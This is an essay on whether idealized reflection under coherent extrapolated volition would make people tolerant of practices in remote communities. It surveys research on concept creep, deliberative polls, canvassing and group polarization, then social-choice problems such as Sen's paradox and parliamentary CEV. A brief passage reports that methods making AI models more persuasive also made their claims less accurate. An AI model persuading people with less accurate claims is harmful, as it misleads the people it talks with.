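Even if objections to the worst practices led people to abandon them, people might still find just as much to object to. An experiment published in 2018 by David Levari, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues gives one reason to think so. They showed people hundreds of dots, one at a time, in shades from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. When the researchers showed fewer blue dots, participants started calling dots blue that they had earlier called purple. The effect persisted even when the researchers warned people about it and paid them to resist it. Something similar happened when people picked out threatening faces and the most threatening ones became rare.

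In another of their experiments, participants acted as an ethics committee and decided which scientific studies to allow. As clearly unethical proposals became less common, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones. This is closer to interference than anything the students did in Riverside, because a committee that rejects a proposal stops someone else from acting. But an ethics committee's job is to find fault, and the participants made their judgments in a single session. People who hear about a remote community may not respond the same way over many years.

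If the same tendency operates on a larger scale, people would keep finding new things to object to. Suppose every community gave up animal fights. A few generations later, people might feel about horse racing as their ancestors had felt about the fights, and if horse racing ended too, they might start to worry about donkey rides. Their concern would be sincere each time. Counting the objections people have now and subtracting the mistaken ones could therefore greatly underestimate how many objections an extrapolated humanity would have.

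In 2016, the psychologist Nick Haslam described a related change, which he called concept creep. He argued that psychologists had broadened their concepts of abuse, bullying, trauma, mental disorder, addiction and prejudice over several decades. Bullying, for example, first meant repeated, intentional aggression by a child against a less powerful child. Researchers then extended the word to a new kind of case by applying it to adults at work, and to milder cases by relaxing the requirements of repetition and intent.

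A broader concept of harm could revive objections that had been losing support. People who no longer called the sibling relationship degrading might call it abusive, arguing that two children who grow up in the same house can never freely choose each other. Others might call the burning violence against believers. Practices that once drew mainly purity-based objections would then draw victim-based ones, which Strimling's mechanism suggests would persuade more people. These new objections might be right. When psychologists began to count serious neglect as abuse, they drew attention to children who were suffering. But whether the siblings are victims depends on what has happened between them, and a broader definition of abuse can't settle that.

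An idealized reasoner would want to correct for at least some of this. She could start by separating what deserves her attention from what deserves condemnation. Once the fights had ended, she could reasonably spend more time thinking about donkey rides without judging them to be as bad as the fights. A warning wasn't enough to make Levari's participants consistent, so she could also test her own judgments. She could write down her verdicts on a fixed set of examples, judge them again after seeing mostly terrible practices and again after seeing mostly mild ones, and look for differences.

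She would then have to decide which verdicts to keep. To be consistent, she must judge the same donkey ride the same way each time, but she could do that with either a strict or a lenient standard. She would condemn making animals fight to the death by either standard, but she might condemn the donkey rides only by the strict one. Perhaps people see small wrongs more clearly when no large ones distract them, or perhaps they need to remember the large ones to keep small ones in proportion. Levari's experiments also suggest that the "gasp of horrified realization" Yudkowsky hopes for might come simply because people had run out of worse things to look at.

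## Whether deliberation and education make people more tolerant

One of Yudkowsky's four conditions is that people "had grown up farther together", changing one another's minds through long contact. Nobody can observe that, but researchers have brought strangers together for a few minutes or a few days and compared their opinions before and after. Some of these meetings made people milder towards those they disagreed with, and others made people more extreme.

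### A weekend in Dallas

In September 2019, 526 randomly selected registered voters from the United States spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. The event, America in One Room, was a deliberative poll, a method for finding out what the public would think if it had good information and time to discuss it. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports that participants first rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). They received papers giving the best arguments for and against each proposal, which experts with opposing views had checked. They then talked in groups of about 13, with moderators trained to hide their own opinions, and questioned panels of experts who disagreed with one another. Nobody had to vote or reach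 agreement. Afterwards, they rated the proposals again confidentially. A control group of 844 people answered the same questions twice without attending.

Republicans and Democrats started far apart on 26 of the proposals, with many people at both ends of the scale. Their average ratings moved closer together on 22 of these. Some of the largest changes concerned immigrants. Before the weekend, 79% of Republicans wanted to make undocumented immigrants go home before they could apply to live in the United States. Afterwards, 40% did. Democrats, most of whom already opposed this proposal, became more opposed (from 63% to 78%), but the gap narrowed because Republicans moved further. On the economy, the movement often came from Democrats, whose support for giving every newborn child a government-funded bond fell from 62% to 21%.

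Participants who started at either end of the scale, 0 or 10, became less extreme on average on all 26 proposals. Some of this would happen in any second survey, because people at the end of a scale can move in only one direction, but these participants moved significantly more than people in the control group. *Deliberation Can Save Democracy*, an essay by the research team in Persuasion, reports similar patterns from later events on climate change and democratic reform.

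The participants also came to like their opponents more. On a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35. The control group's ratings hardly changed. Fishkin and colleagues explain this by the psychologist Gordon Allport's contact hypothesis, that contact reduces prejudice when groups meet as equals, share a goal, cooperate, and have the support of an institution. Earlier deliberative polls also improved attitudes towards policies that help Roma people in Bulgaria and Aboriginal people in Australia.

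Information alone seems to have much less effect. When the organizers of some earlier deliberative polls gave people the information without any discussion, those people's opinions changed little or not at all. So an outsider who only learned more about the sibling couple might keep her objection, but she might lose it if she also spent a weekend discussing them with people who saw nothing wrong. The couple would still be missing from the discussion. Undocumented immigrants were also missing from the Dallas groups, since all the participants were registered voters, but many participants had undocumented relatives or acquaintances and talked about them. Hardly any outsider, by contrast, has a relative in a community with almost no outside contact.

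Most of the change didn't last. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, combined the 26 ratings into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). The participants' average on immigration fell from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend, but ten months later it had risen to 4.01. There was no clear lasting effect on their policy views compared with the control group, and their warmer feelings towards the other party had also faded considerably.

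Someone who wants to know what these people would think on reflection has to choose between their answers on the Sunday in Dallas and their answers the following July. Fishkin and colleagues favour the Sunday answers, because the arguments were still fresh and the participants hadn't yet gone back to their usual friends, their usual news and an unusually bitter election campaign. That is reasonable, and an idealized process could keep the arguments fresh indefinitely. But the participants may have changed their views partly because they had spent three days among pleasant people who disagreed with them. If someone had changed back by July, the survey couldn't show whether she had reconsidered or had forgotten what she learned.

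Their voting preferences suggest that the weekend had a lasting effect. Shortly before the 2020 election, the participants preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump by 28 percentage points, and the control group preferred him by 4. The participants were already slightly more liberal and better educated before the weekend, which may explain part of this difference. But a statistical model that allowed for their earlier views still underestimated how many of those in the middle would choose Biden. Fishkin and colleagues think the weekend gave participants a lasting interest in politics. But someone more interested in politics isn't necessarily more tolerant, and she could become more eager to see her objections enforced.

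### Ten minutes on the doorstep

In 2014 the journal *Science* published a study claiming that a short conversation could lastingly change people's opinions about gay marriage. As Retraction Watch's *Science advances incrementally* (2016) recounts, the journal retracted it months later, after the first author admitted to falsifying some of the details. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, political scientists who had found the problems while trying to repeat the study, then ran a similar experiment.

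Broockman and Kalla (2016) sent 56 canvassers to the homes of voters in Miami to talk about transgender people for about ten minutes. Using a method now known as deep canvassing, they asked each voter to describe a time when others had judged them negatively for being different, and then to consider whether the experience helped them understand what transgender people go through. Other voters had a conversation about recycling. The researchers then sent the 501 people who came to the door surveys that seemed unrelated to the visit. Those who had talked about transgender people rated them about 10 points higher on a feeling thermometer than those who had talked about recycling, a larger difference than the rise in Americans' ratings of gay men and lesbians between 1998 and 2012. The first group was still more accepting three months later.

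They also gave more support to a law against discrimination, once the survey explained what "transgender" meant. An advertisement against such laws temporarily lowered support in both groups, but the difference between them remained. This complicates the idea of tolerance, because a law against discrimination interferes with landlords and employers. Many voters became more accepting of one group and therefore more willing to have the state restrain another. Similarly, an outsider who came to sympathize with the sibling couple might want an AI to stop their neighbours from shunning them.

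Kalla and Broockman (2019), in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*, later tested which part of the conversation mattered by having canvassers talk to voters about unauthorized immigrants. In the full version, canvassers listened without judging, told stories about immigrants they knew, and asked about a time when someone had shown the voter compassion. They also corrected misconceptions and argued for more welcoming policies. The shorter version left out the stories and kept the arguments. The full conversation reduced hostile attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations on average, and the change lasted at least four months, while the shorter version had no detectable effect.

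An effect of 0.08 standard deviations is small. Voters who had the full conversation strongly supported 33% of the welcoming policies listed, compared with 29% among those who had talked about something else. Length might also have mattered, since the full conversations lasted about eleven minutes and the shorter ones five. But in a second experiment, on attitudes to transgender people, Kalla and Broockman didn't find that longer conversations worked better. Canvassers in that experiment who showed a video of other people's stories did as well as those who also exchanged their own. *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?* (Kalla and Broockman, 2023) later tested several ways of using stories separately and found support for "perspective-getting", which means hearing about the experiences of someone in the other group.

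This fits Hare's belief that people need to imagine another person's life from the inside. It also suggests that considering more arguments, Arbital's second direction for extrapolation, is less powerful than one might expect. But the canvassers had chosen their stories to persuade people. Before the immigration experiment, they spent about six weeks testing prompts on voters. For instance, they dropped a question about a time when the voter had shown someone compassion, because it didn't do enough to help people understand the immigrants' experience.

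Stories make listeners care more about whoever is in them, but this only sometimes makes listeners more tolerant. Someone who wanted to make them less tolerant could also tell stories. A woman who had fled the siblings' community might quickly turn a tolerant listener against the couple by describing what her own brother did to her there. The believer could describe what the holy text had meant to her dying father. The fighting animals can't tell their own stories, so listeners will hear about them only if someone else speaks for them.

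### Like-minded company

*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) reports an experiment with 63 people from two cities in Colorado. People from Boulder, which is mostly liberal, and Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative, met in separate groups to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives became more conservative. Members of the same group also agreed with one another more after the discussion, even when they recorded their opinions anonymously.

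Cass Sunstein, one of the researchers, calls this tendency the law of group polarization and gives two main causes. One is a lopsided pool of arguments. Suppose six believers meet to discuss the burning of the text. Each knows two reasons for stopping it that the others haven't thought of, and one also knows a reason for leaving it alone. If they all speak freely, everyone will know twelve reasons for interfering and one against. Each could respond sensibly to them and still end up more determined to stop the burning. The other cause is comparison with others. A believer who wants her friends to think her devout may take a stronger line when she finds that they are as devout as she is.

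Discussion can also change how severely people want to punish. *Deliberating About Dollars* (Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman, 2000) studied more than 500 mock juries with over 3,000 members in total. When the juries decided how much money a wrongdoer should pay, they systematically chose more than their median member had favoured beforehand. The researchers think that people arguing for a larger sum have a rhetorical advantage. When the juries rated on a scale how severe the punishment should be, discussion raised the high ratings and lowered the low ones. A group that is angry with the organizers of the animal fights might therefore talk itself into a harsher punishment than most of its members first wanted, while a group that thinks the fights are a minor matter might become more lenient.

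### Moral conviction

People can hold the same opinion with different degrees of moral conviction, as Luttrell and Togans (2021) point out. One person may refuse meat because she thinks producing it is wrong, and another because he dislikes the taste. The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues measure moral conviction by asking people how closely an opinion connects to their core moral beliefs.

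In an experiment that Skitka, Christopher Bauman and Edward Sargis published in 2005, students expected to meet another student who strongly supported abortion rights. They took a seat in a room where the other student's belongings lay on a chair, and those who opposed abortion with more moral conviction sat further from that chair. The researchers also asked small groups to work out a procedure for settling a disputed issue. Groups whose members held opposing views with strong moral conviction were less friendly and had more trouble agreeing on a procedure. Jennifer Wright and two colleagues reported in 2008 that people shared less with someone whose view differed from theirs when they saw the issue as moral.

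*The Psychology of Moral Conviction*, a 2021 review, links strong moral conviction to intolerance of disagreement and resistance to procedural solutions.

 A person with strong conviction cares more about getting the right outcome than about who decides or how.

This counts against the expectation that reflective people would keep their objections but refuse to interfere. Toleration usually depends on a rule that both sides can accept, and people seem least willing to accept such a rule where they object most seriously. Almost all the objections to the three remote communities are moral. Refusing every compromise about the siblings does harm even though they live thousands of miles away, while wanting to sit far from them does not. However, these findings describe people as they are, and a person may refuse a compromise because nobody has given her a good reason to accept one.

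### Education, humility and skill at reasoning

In 1954 the sociologist Samuel Stouffer asked several thousand Americans whether a communist, a socialist or an atheist should be free to give a speech in their town or teach in a college. More educated people were more willing to allow it, and many later surveys found the same. But John Sullivan, James Piereson and George Marcus objected in 1979 that Stouffer had asked mostly about left-wing groups, which educated people may have disliked less. The three researchers instead let each person name the group she liked least and then asked what its members should be free to do. With this method, the link between education and tolerance was much weaker.

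Their method suits the strict sense of toleration, which requires an objection, but it didn't settle whether education makes people more tolerant. In 1989 Lawrence Bobo and Frederick Licari found that more educated people were more tolerant even of groups they viewed negatively.

Mark Brandt and Jarret Crawford raised a similar doubt about intelligence in 2016. Using an American survey that covered 24 groups, they found that people with low and high scores on a vocabulary test both expressed prejudice, but against different groups. Low scorers were more hostile to groups seen as liberal or unconventional, such as atheists and gay people, while high scorers were more hostile to groups seen as conservative or conventional, such as Christian fundamentalists and big business.

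Brandt and Crawford's result is compatible with Bobo and Licari's, because people can dislike a group without wanting to restrict it. If Brandt and Crawford's result extends to remote communities, an educated outsider might feel friendlier than other people do towards the sibling couple, and more contemptuous of the crowd at the animal fights. She might also have little patience with the believer. Education may not cause any of these differences, since people who stay in education longer differ from others in many ways to begin with.

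Intellectual humility, the recognition that one's beliefs may be wrong, seems a more direct route to tolerance. Mark Leary and colleagues reported in 2017 that more humble people were less inclined to judge others for their religious opinions. Again, the humility may not have caused the tolerance. In 2013, Philip Fernbach and colleagues tried to produce humility by asking people to explain, step by step, how a policy they supported or opposed would work. People realized that they understood less than they had thought, and their opinions became more moderate. Crawford and John Ruscio repeated the experiment three times in work published in 2021. People again admitted to understanding less than they had thought, but their opinions did not become more moderate. Considering the burdens of judgment that Rawls described may therefore convince people that they are fallible without making them any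 less certain that the siblings are doing wrong.

Being good at reasoning may even help people defend what they already believe. Dan Kahan and colleagues gave over a thousand Americans a table of numbers and asked what it implied. They told some that the table came from a trial of a skin cream, and others that it concerned a ban on carrying concealed handguns. People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream question. On the handgun question, they did better mainly when the correct answer suited their politics, so the most numerate liberals and conservatives disagreed most.

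Other researchers have had trouble confirming this. In 2023 Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large, representative American sample. Critics also point out that someone with good reasons for a belief can sensibly scrutinize evidence against it more closely. So there is little basis for saying that clever people are generally more biased, or for expecting cleverness alone to remove bias.

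### Which conditions matter

The Dallas and Colorado experiments had opposite results, but they differed in several ways. The Dallas groups included members of both parties, read balanced papers, had neutral moderators, heard panels of rival experts, and met over several days without having to agree. Each Colorado group included only one side, had no expert panels, and tried to reach a joint decision. We can't tell from comparing the two experiments which of these differences mattered.

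In a Finnish experiment published in 2015, Kimmo Grönlund, Kaisa Herne and Maija Setälä put people with similar opinions about immigration into some groups and people with different opinions into others. They otherwise treated the groups alike, giving all of them information, moderators and rules for fair discussion. Contrary to Sunstein's law, the like-minded groups did not polarize, and people who had been hostile to immigration became more accepting even when they talked only to one another. Balanced information and a good moderator may therefore offset some of the harm of like-minded company. However, this was one experiment on one issue, and Finnish volunteers willing to spend a day discussing immigration may have been unusually open-minded.

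Fishkin and colleagues suggest why such conditions help. Following the psychologist Ziva Kunda, they distinguish reasoning aimed at accuracy from reasoning aimed at a conclusion the person already prefers. People try harder to be accurate when they expect to justify their judgments to others and think those judgments will have consequences. A woman who has to explain to a sceptical stranger why the siblings should separate will probably prepare better reasons than she would need among friends, and she may find she has fewer than she thought.

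It is less clear how much moral conviction limits these effects. Many people surely saw immigration as a moral issue, and the Dallas participants still changed their minds about it. But the Dallas agenda didn't include abortion or any religious practice, so the results don't show what would happen if believers spent a weekend with people who burn their sacred text. The two groups might like each other much more afterward and still disagree completely about the burning.

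### Help from AI

AI systems can already take part in discussions of this kind. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a system called the Habermas Machine. Members of a small group write down their opinions on a political question, and the system drafts statements that it predicts the whole group will endorse. The members criticize the draft they like best, and the system revises it. In experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain, participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators, and groups were less divided afterward.

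People can endorse the same statement without agreeing about much else. Believers and atheists might all accept that people may burn their own copies of a holy book as long as they don't send pictures of the burning to anyone who would mind. The believers would still object to the burning, so the statement would be a compromise.

The same abilities also make AI systems good at persuasion. In 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published experiments in which almost 77,000 people in Britain talked about politics with AI models. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, reports that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

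If someone stops objecting to the sibling couple after a long conversation with such a system, it will be hard to know whether she has reflected or been talked into it. She may not know herself, since people who have been skilfully persuaded usually think they have heard good arguments. A partial check would be to have an equally skilful system argue the other side, as the Dallas organizers invited rival experts, and see whether she keeps her new opinion. That would only help if the right sides were represented. They are obvious in the sibling case, but a debate about the animal fights could easily leave out the animals' interests.

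### From a weekend to an idealized process

None of these researchers asked people whether they would want someone to stop a practice in a community they would never meet. The longest discussion lasted a few days, and much of its effect was gone within a year. If people had thousands of years together, their views might change much more, or the changes might cancel out. We can't tell which from the size of an effect after one weekend.

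The causes of these effects may be a better guide than their size to what idealized reflection would do. Groups polarize partly because their members hear mostly arguments for one side. If everyone knew every relevant argument, as Yudkowsky's "knew more" would require, that cause would disappear, even among people who talked only to those who agreed with them. The desire for friends' approval would not disappear in the same way. A believer could know every argument for leaving the burning alone and still not want to be the first of her friends to say she was persuaded. She might ask the AI to leave this influence out, or ask to keep it because she thinks her friends' approval has kept her faithful.

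## How coherent extrapolated volition treats the objections that survive

Even if reflection removed nearly every objection to the three remote communities, they could still be in danger. An AI that acts on everyone's wishes has to combine the remaining objections with everything else people want, and under some ways of combining them, a few determined objectors can outweigh millions of people who no longer object. Nosy preferences, which are preferences about how other people live, can cause problems even when only two people are involved.

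### Sen's paradox

In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen showed this with a story about one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel notorious for its sex scenes. A prude would most like nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than let a lewd acquaintance enjoy it. The lewd man would rather read it himself than have nobody read it, but he would most like the prude to read it.

Sen asked how society should rank the three outcomes if it follows two rules. Under the liberty rule, each man has the final say when two outcomes differ only in whether he himself reads the book. Under the unanimity rule, one outcome ranks above another if both men prefer it. Together the rules give these results:

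- Nobody reading the book ranks above the prude reading it, because that is the prude's decision and he would rather not.
- The lewd man reading it ranks above nobody reading it, because that is the lewd man's decision and he would like to.
- The prude reading it ranks above the lewd man reading it, because both men prefer that.

Every outcome therefore ranks below another, so society can't choose any without breaking a rule. The conflict comes from the nosy preferences. If each man cared only about his own reading, the lewd man would read the book, the prude wouldn't, and that would satisfy both rules.

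An AI that acted only on agreement would give the book to the prude. Both men would prefer this to the lewd man having it, but the prude would be reading a book he never wanted to open, just to keep it from someone else. Sen later suggested a solution: a person who respects other people's liberty may not want all his own preferences to count. If the lewd man decided that the prude's reading was none of his business, the preferences that counted would no longer be unanimous, and the lewd man would get the book. CEV allows this solution because it takes into account which of their desires people want it to include. But the solution depends on somebody wanting a nosy preference excluded, and the believer doesn't want hers excluded.

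### How the 2004 rules weigh "yes" and "no"

Yudkowsky's 2004 paper on CEV gives a shared wish more weight when more people hold it, when they feel it more strongly, and when it rests on a more settled philosophy. Opposition reduces that weight, though by less if the opponents contradict themselves. Yudkowsky suggests that a minor, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference held by 10%.

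He gave no formula, but a crude one shows how such rules could affect the people who burn the text. Multiply the number of people on each side by the strength of their wishes. Suppose 800 million believers object to the burning with a strength of 5 each, and the community's 4,000 members want to keep their rite, with a strength of 100 each. The believers win by 4 billion to 400,000. People who don't care about the outcome make no difference, but if 4 billion others wanted the community left alone, with a strength of just 1 each, the community would narrowly win.

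Yudkowsky hoped that hostile wishes would tend to cancel out. Catholics and Protestants in Belfast hated each other, so their wishes pulled in opposite directions. Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, so their wishes add up, which he compares to the photons in a laser. This is a good reason to expect feuds to have little influence on CEV. But a tiny community has too few members to cancel out its critics' objections, even if they hate those critics. People who hate one another could still all object to the sibling couple, and their objections would add up as loving wishes do.

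The rules also require less agreement to prevent something than to make it happen, and the narrower the range of futures people want to avoid, the less agreement they need. Yudkowsky imagines a case where people's extremely distant future selves would probably place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could understand. He thinks the AI shouldn't then encourage people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

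This rule restrains people who want to impose a practice on others. A believer who wanted every community on Earth to honour the text would need very wide agreement, because she would be steering everyone into one narrow kind of future. If she only wants the burning stopped, she needs much less agreement, because she is asking the AI to rule out one narrow thing. Objectors to the sibling couple and the animal fights also want something stopped, so they need less agreement too. Yudkowsky meant the rule as a form of caution, but it would make interference easier in all three cases.

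The community that burns the text can also say "no", because it doesn't want the AI to interfere. The rules don't specify whether the community's "no" to the AI takes priority over the believer's "no" to the fire. If the AI treated its own interference as the thing to prevent, the community would have the advantage.

Warnings also lose less force than recommendations as extrapolation distance grows. If people would eventually be horrified by animal fights for reasons they can't understand now, that horror could still stop the fights. If they would eventually be horrified by sibling couples, that horror could also stop those relationships, and nobody alive today could check whether it was justified.

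Yudkowsky also suggested that CEV should choose a small set of background rules instead of managing the details of people's lives. These rules would seem like facts of nature, such as aging, rather than laws. This approach might spare a particular couple, but it could still end a whole kind of practice. For example, an AI could stop the burning by arranging the world so that copies of the text never catch fire.

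Yudkowsky's correction two days later moved all these rules out of the initial design, so that a strong enough win could rewrite the whole system. This removes both the objectors' advantage in saying "no" and the restraint on people who want to impose a way of life. The fate of the three communities would then depend mostly on which successor system people chose.

### When the objectors are a minority

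Yudkowsky worried about that choice and asked what would happen if only 20% of people were nice, or would become nice when extrapolated. History doesn't rule this out, because such a minority could account for all the famous acts of kindness. The other 80% wouldn't vote to make themselves miserable, but they might permit the torture of artificial minds. They might also vote to exclude the 20% from the process, or to make sure they grew up selfish too.

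In this scenario the nosy preferences belong to the nice people, who want to protect victims they will never meet. Yudkowsky refused to add a safeguard for them, because he thought programmers who adjusted CEV until it came out right might as well abandon it. But he would let the programmers refuse to run it: "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." They could then try another starting point, such as an idealized generic human with an initial push towards altruism. He allowed them about three tries, since a programmer who kept going until he liked the result would be choosing it himself.

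According to Arbital, a minority with strong feelings might do better than this suggests. Once a superintelligence could give people almost anything, few would gain much from hurting animals. Even a small group strongly opposed to animal cruelty should then be able to prevent it without seizing control of the AI. The crowds at the animal fights might be just as happy watching lifelike machines that feel nothing. The objectors would then get what they want while others lost almost nothing.

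The objectors would still have to give something up. Arbital gives several reasons against extrapolating the animals too and giving them votes of their own. People might be wrong to think that animals matter so much, and extrapolated animals might have very strange wishes, such as to rule over other animals that suffer. It also seems fair to ask people who care about animals to use some of their bargaining power to protect them, since not everyone agrees that animals should be protected without anyone bargaining for it. An animal's safety would therefore depend on how many people cared about it and on what else they wanted. Someone who wanted both to rescue the animals and to separate the siblings might have to choose between the two.

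The same reasoning could help the believers, because most of humanity gains nothing when someone burns a text. If a small group can stop a practice that few people value, it can do so whether or not the practice has a victim. The siblings value their relationship enormously, but they have only two people's bargaining power to defend it.

A commenter on Arbital argues that the wealth a superintelligence would create for everyone would make such bargains nearly irrelevant only to the extent that people want happy, normal lives. Many people also have preferences about what happens in the rest of the world, and no amount of wealth can both keep the siblings together and separate them.

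### Parliamentary CEV and the fanatics

Arbital's claim about animals relies on an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In 2009 he proposed that someone unsure which moral theory is right could imagine a parliament where delegates representing each theory bargain over what to do. Parliamentary CEV gives each extrapolated person a delegate instead. A delegate who cares a lot about one decision can give way on others in exchange for support on that one.

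The delegates must bargain as though a lottery would settle the final vote, so that a proposal with 1% of the votes would have a 1% chance of winning. The proposal with the most votes actually wins, but if the delegates bargained expecting that, any 51% could agree on a plan and ignore everyone else. Expecting a lottery gives them a reason to make concessions to small groups. Without a deal, each delegate expects an equal chance of getting exactly what they want, so none will accept a deal that looks worse than this "random-dictator baseline".

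In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023), Thomas Cederborg explains how much power this gives to people who want others to suffer. He imagines a tiny group of fanatics who sincerely believe that everyone else is a heretic and deserves the worst punishment the AI can devise. The fanatics would give up a small chance of that punishment for a large chance of a lesser one. Even the small chance frightens the heretics' delegates so much that they agree to vote for the lesser punishment, so it wins. The lesser punishment can still be unimaginably cruel, as long as the AI can think of something far worse.

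Simple arithmetic shows how few fanatics this takes. Count the good outcome that everyone else wants as 1, an empty future as 0, and the fanatics' preferred outcome as −B, so that it is B times as bad as the good outcome is good. If fanatics make up a share f of the population, everyone else expects the good outcome with probability 1 − f and the fanatics' outcome with probability f. The value of the baseline to everyone else is therefore:

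(1 − f) − fB

This is negative once f exceeds 1/(1 + B).

| Share of fanatics (f) | How bad their outcome is (B) | Everyone else's baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | about 0.90 |
| 1% | 100 | −0.01 |
| 1% | 1,000 | −9.01 |

In the first row, the fanatics are only a thousandth of the population, but everyone else would give up about a tenth of what the future is worth to them to avoid the lottery. In the second row, everyone else would rather have an empty future than face the lottery, so they would let the fanatics use all the world's resources in return for a promise not to hurt anyone. In the third row, they would accept the certainty of an outcome nine times as bad as the good outcome is good. If B were a million, about one fanatic per million people, or roughly 8,000 in a world of 8 billion, would be enough to make the baseline negative.

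Few objectors are fanatics like these, but milder cruelty also gives an objector an advantage. A believer who only wants the community to stop burning the text threatens it with the loss of a rite. If she also wants its members to suffer for the burning, she threatens them with much more, and their delegates will concede more to avoid it. The parliament would therefore give more influence to the objectors who had benefited least from reflection.

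Cederborg assumes that each delegate represents his person perfectly, so the problem doesn't come from bad extrapolation. He also assumes that the parliament takes a single vote, on which successor AI to build, and that the fanatics are not bluffing. His argument also requires the fanatics to prefer the certainty of a lesser punishment to a small chance of the greatest one. If they wanted exactly the opposite of what everyone else wanted, with equal strength, no deal could improve on the baseline for both sides. The fanatics would then vote for the worst punishment and lose, because the lottery never takes place.

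The size of B is another assumption. Extreme suffering in humans and animals is probably much worse than their greatest happiness is good, but a superintelligence might design minds whose greatest happiness is as good as their worst suffering is bad. If it did, B would be 1, and the fanatics would need to make up half the population before the baseline became negative.

The parliament is safe only if idealized reflection removes the wish to torture heretics from almost every single person. It may do so for nearly everyone who now expresses that wish, but Moorhouse and MacAskill's doubts about convergence are a reason not to count on so few exceptions. Hare hoped that fanatics would be too rare to matter much, but even very rare ones could matter a great deal in this parliament.

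Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a note he added to Arbital in 2023, using the figures of 1% and 100. He agreed that it was more than enough reason not to start from a random-dictator baseline. He also wrote that anyone who couldn't reliably spot such a problem, possibly including himself, wasn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

### Letting people block preferences about themselves

In a follow-up essay, *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), Cederborg considers one possible repair, which is to drop the pretence of a lottery and let the delegates bargain knowing that the most votes win. This change would stop a tiny group, such as a few fanatics, from dominating everyone else. But any majority that voted together, however narrow, could then do whatever it liked to the rest, including the siblings if it found them disgusting.

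Cederborg's 2023 essay proposes instead that the AI count a preference about a person only if it amounts to concern for her well-being or if she would approve of the AI counting it. Everyone would have this protection. The fanatics' wish to see heretics suffer would no longer count, so they would have nothing to threaten anyone with.

The rule would also protect the siblings from people who merely find them revolting. It would protect them less from a critic who wanted to separate them for their own good, because she might sincerely care about their well-being, as Augustine cared about the people he wanted to force back into the church. A believer could try to avoid the rule by saying that her preference is about the text, which isn't a person. To apply the rule, someone would have to decide what a preference is about and whose idea of well-being matters.

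The animal fights raise a harder problem because the objector cares about the animals, as she would say, and also wants to control the organizers, as they would say. The AI can count her preference if it is about the animals but must ignore it if it is about the organizers, because they would never approve of it and it isn't concern for *their* well-being.

This problem is much less serious when the victims are human. A slave owner could block other people's wish that he free his slaves, because that wish is about him. But the slaves could block his wish to own them. The animals can't do the same, because the rule protects only those whom the AI extrapolates. For the same reason, the rule would fail to protect any artificial minds that somebody created in order to hurt them.

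Cederborg doesn't claim that the rule is enough to make an AI safe. In a comment on *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, he rejects a suggestion to add two other constraints to the parliament. He objects that ordinary people would still have no meaningful influence over which preferences about them the AI adopts. He thinks that without such influence, almost all of them should expect the AI to be worse for them than extinction.

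Cederborg's 2025 essay extends the argument to every AI that does what a group wants. In its example, Dave likes to crack his knuckles and wants to go on liking it. Everyone else wants him to stop being that sort of person, and the AI could change him without side effects. They all feel equally strongly, disagree about nothing else, and have no views about individual autonomy. Cederborg argues that an AI that does what the group wants must change Dave, while one that gives people influence over preferences about themselves must leave him alone, so no AI can be both. This case is purer than Sen's because the only thing in dispute is other people's nosy preference about Dave.

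Cederborg argues that a group would not necessarily object if an AI hurt its members, because a group has no wishes until somebody chooses a method for combining its members' wishes, and different methods produce groups that want very different things. He compares a group and its members to a man and his cells. A man who wanted to upload his mind to a computer might want all his cells to die, and nobody would conclude from this that the AI had misunderstood him.

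Dave's case shows that an AI of this kind can't guarantee anyone's liberty, not that it would take liberty away. Cederborg stipulates that nobody has a view about autonomy, but people who expect reflection to produce toleration think most of us would come to have one. If they are right, the group would want the AI to leave Dave alone. He would still depend on everyone else's continuing good will, whereas Cederborg's rule would protect him even without it.

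In the discussion of *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Seth Herd agrees that people should examine such proposals early, but he doubts that anyone will use them for the first very capable AIs. He expects developers to build AIs that follow instructions, partly because they would rather have an AI that serves their own goals than everyone's. Another commenter adds that combining thousands of people's values means choosing how to resolve their disagreements, so whoever makes that choice is aligning the AI to their own idea of what is good. Cederborg replies to Herd that an instruction-following AI could be a step towards a later one that acts for humanity. Arbital describes such a path, with a limited AI first and CEV afterwards, and there might be little time between the two to find mistakes.

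### Leaving out people who don't care about others

Arbital describes a fallback in case most of humanity turns out to be selfish. The AI would first extrapolate everyone and work out what they jointly want. It would then extrapolate only the people who contributed to the project, weighted by how much they contributed, and ask them whether that result is too horrible to allow. They could reject the result but not edit it. If they rejected it, the AI would extrapolate humanity again, leaving out the parts of people that would, if they had the power, act alone without concern for other people's wishes or welfare. If the contributors rejected the new result too, the AI would shut down.

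Arbital's reply to the objection that excluding selfish people is unfair is that those who think it acceptable to disregard others have no grounds for complaint when others disregard them. But the exclusion gives only the contributors the power to block a future. They are unlikely to use it to protect the siblings, since separating one couple would hardly make a whole future too horrible to allow.

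The fallback would exclude a fanatic who simply wants heretics to suffer, but it might not exclude a persecutor who cared deeply about other people's welfare, studied what they would want, and concluded that only force could save their souls.

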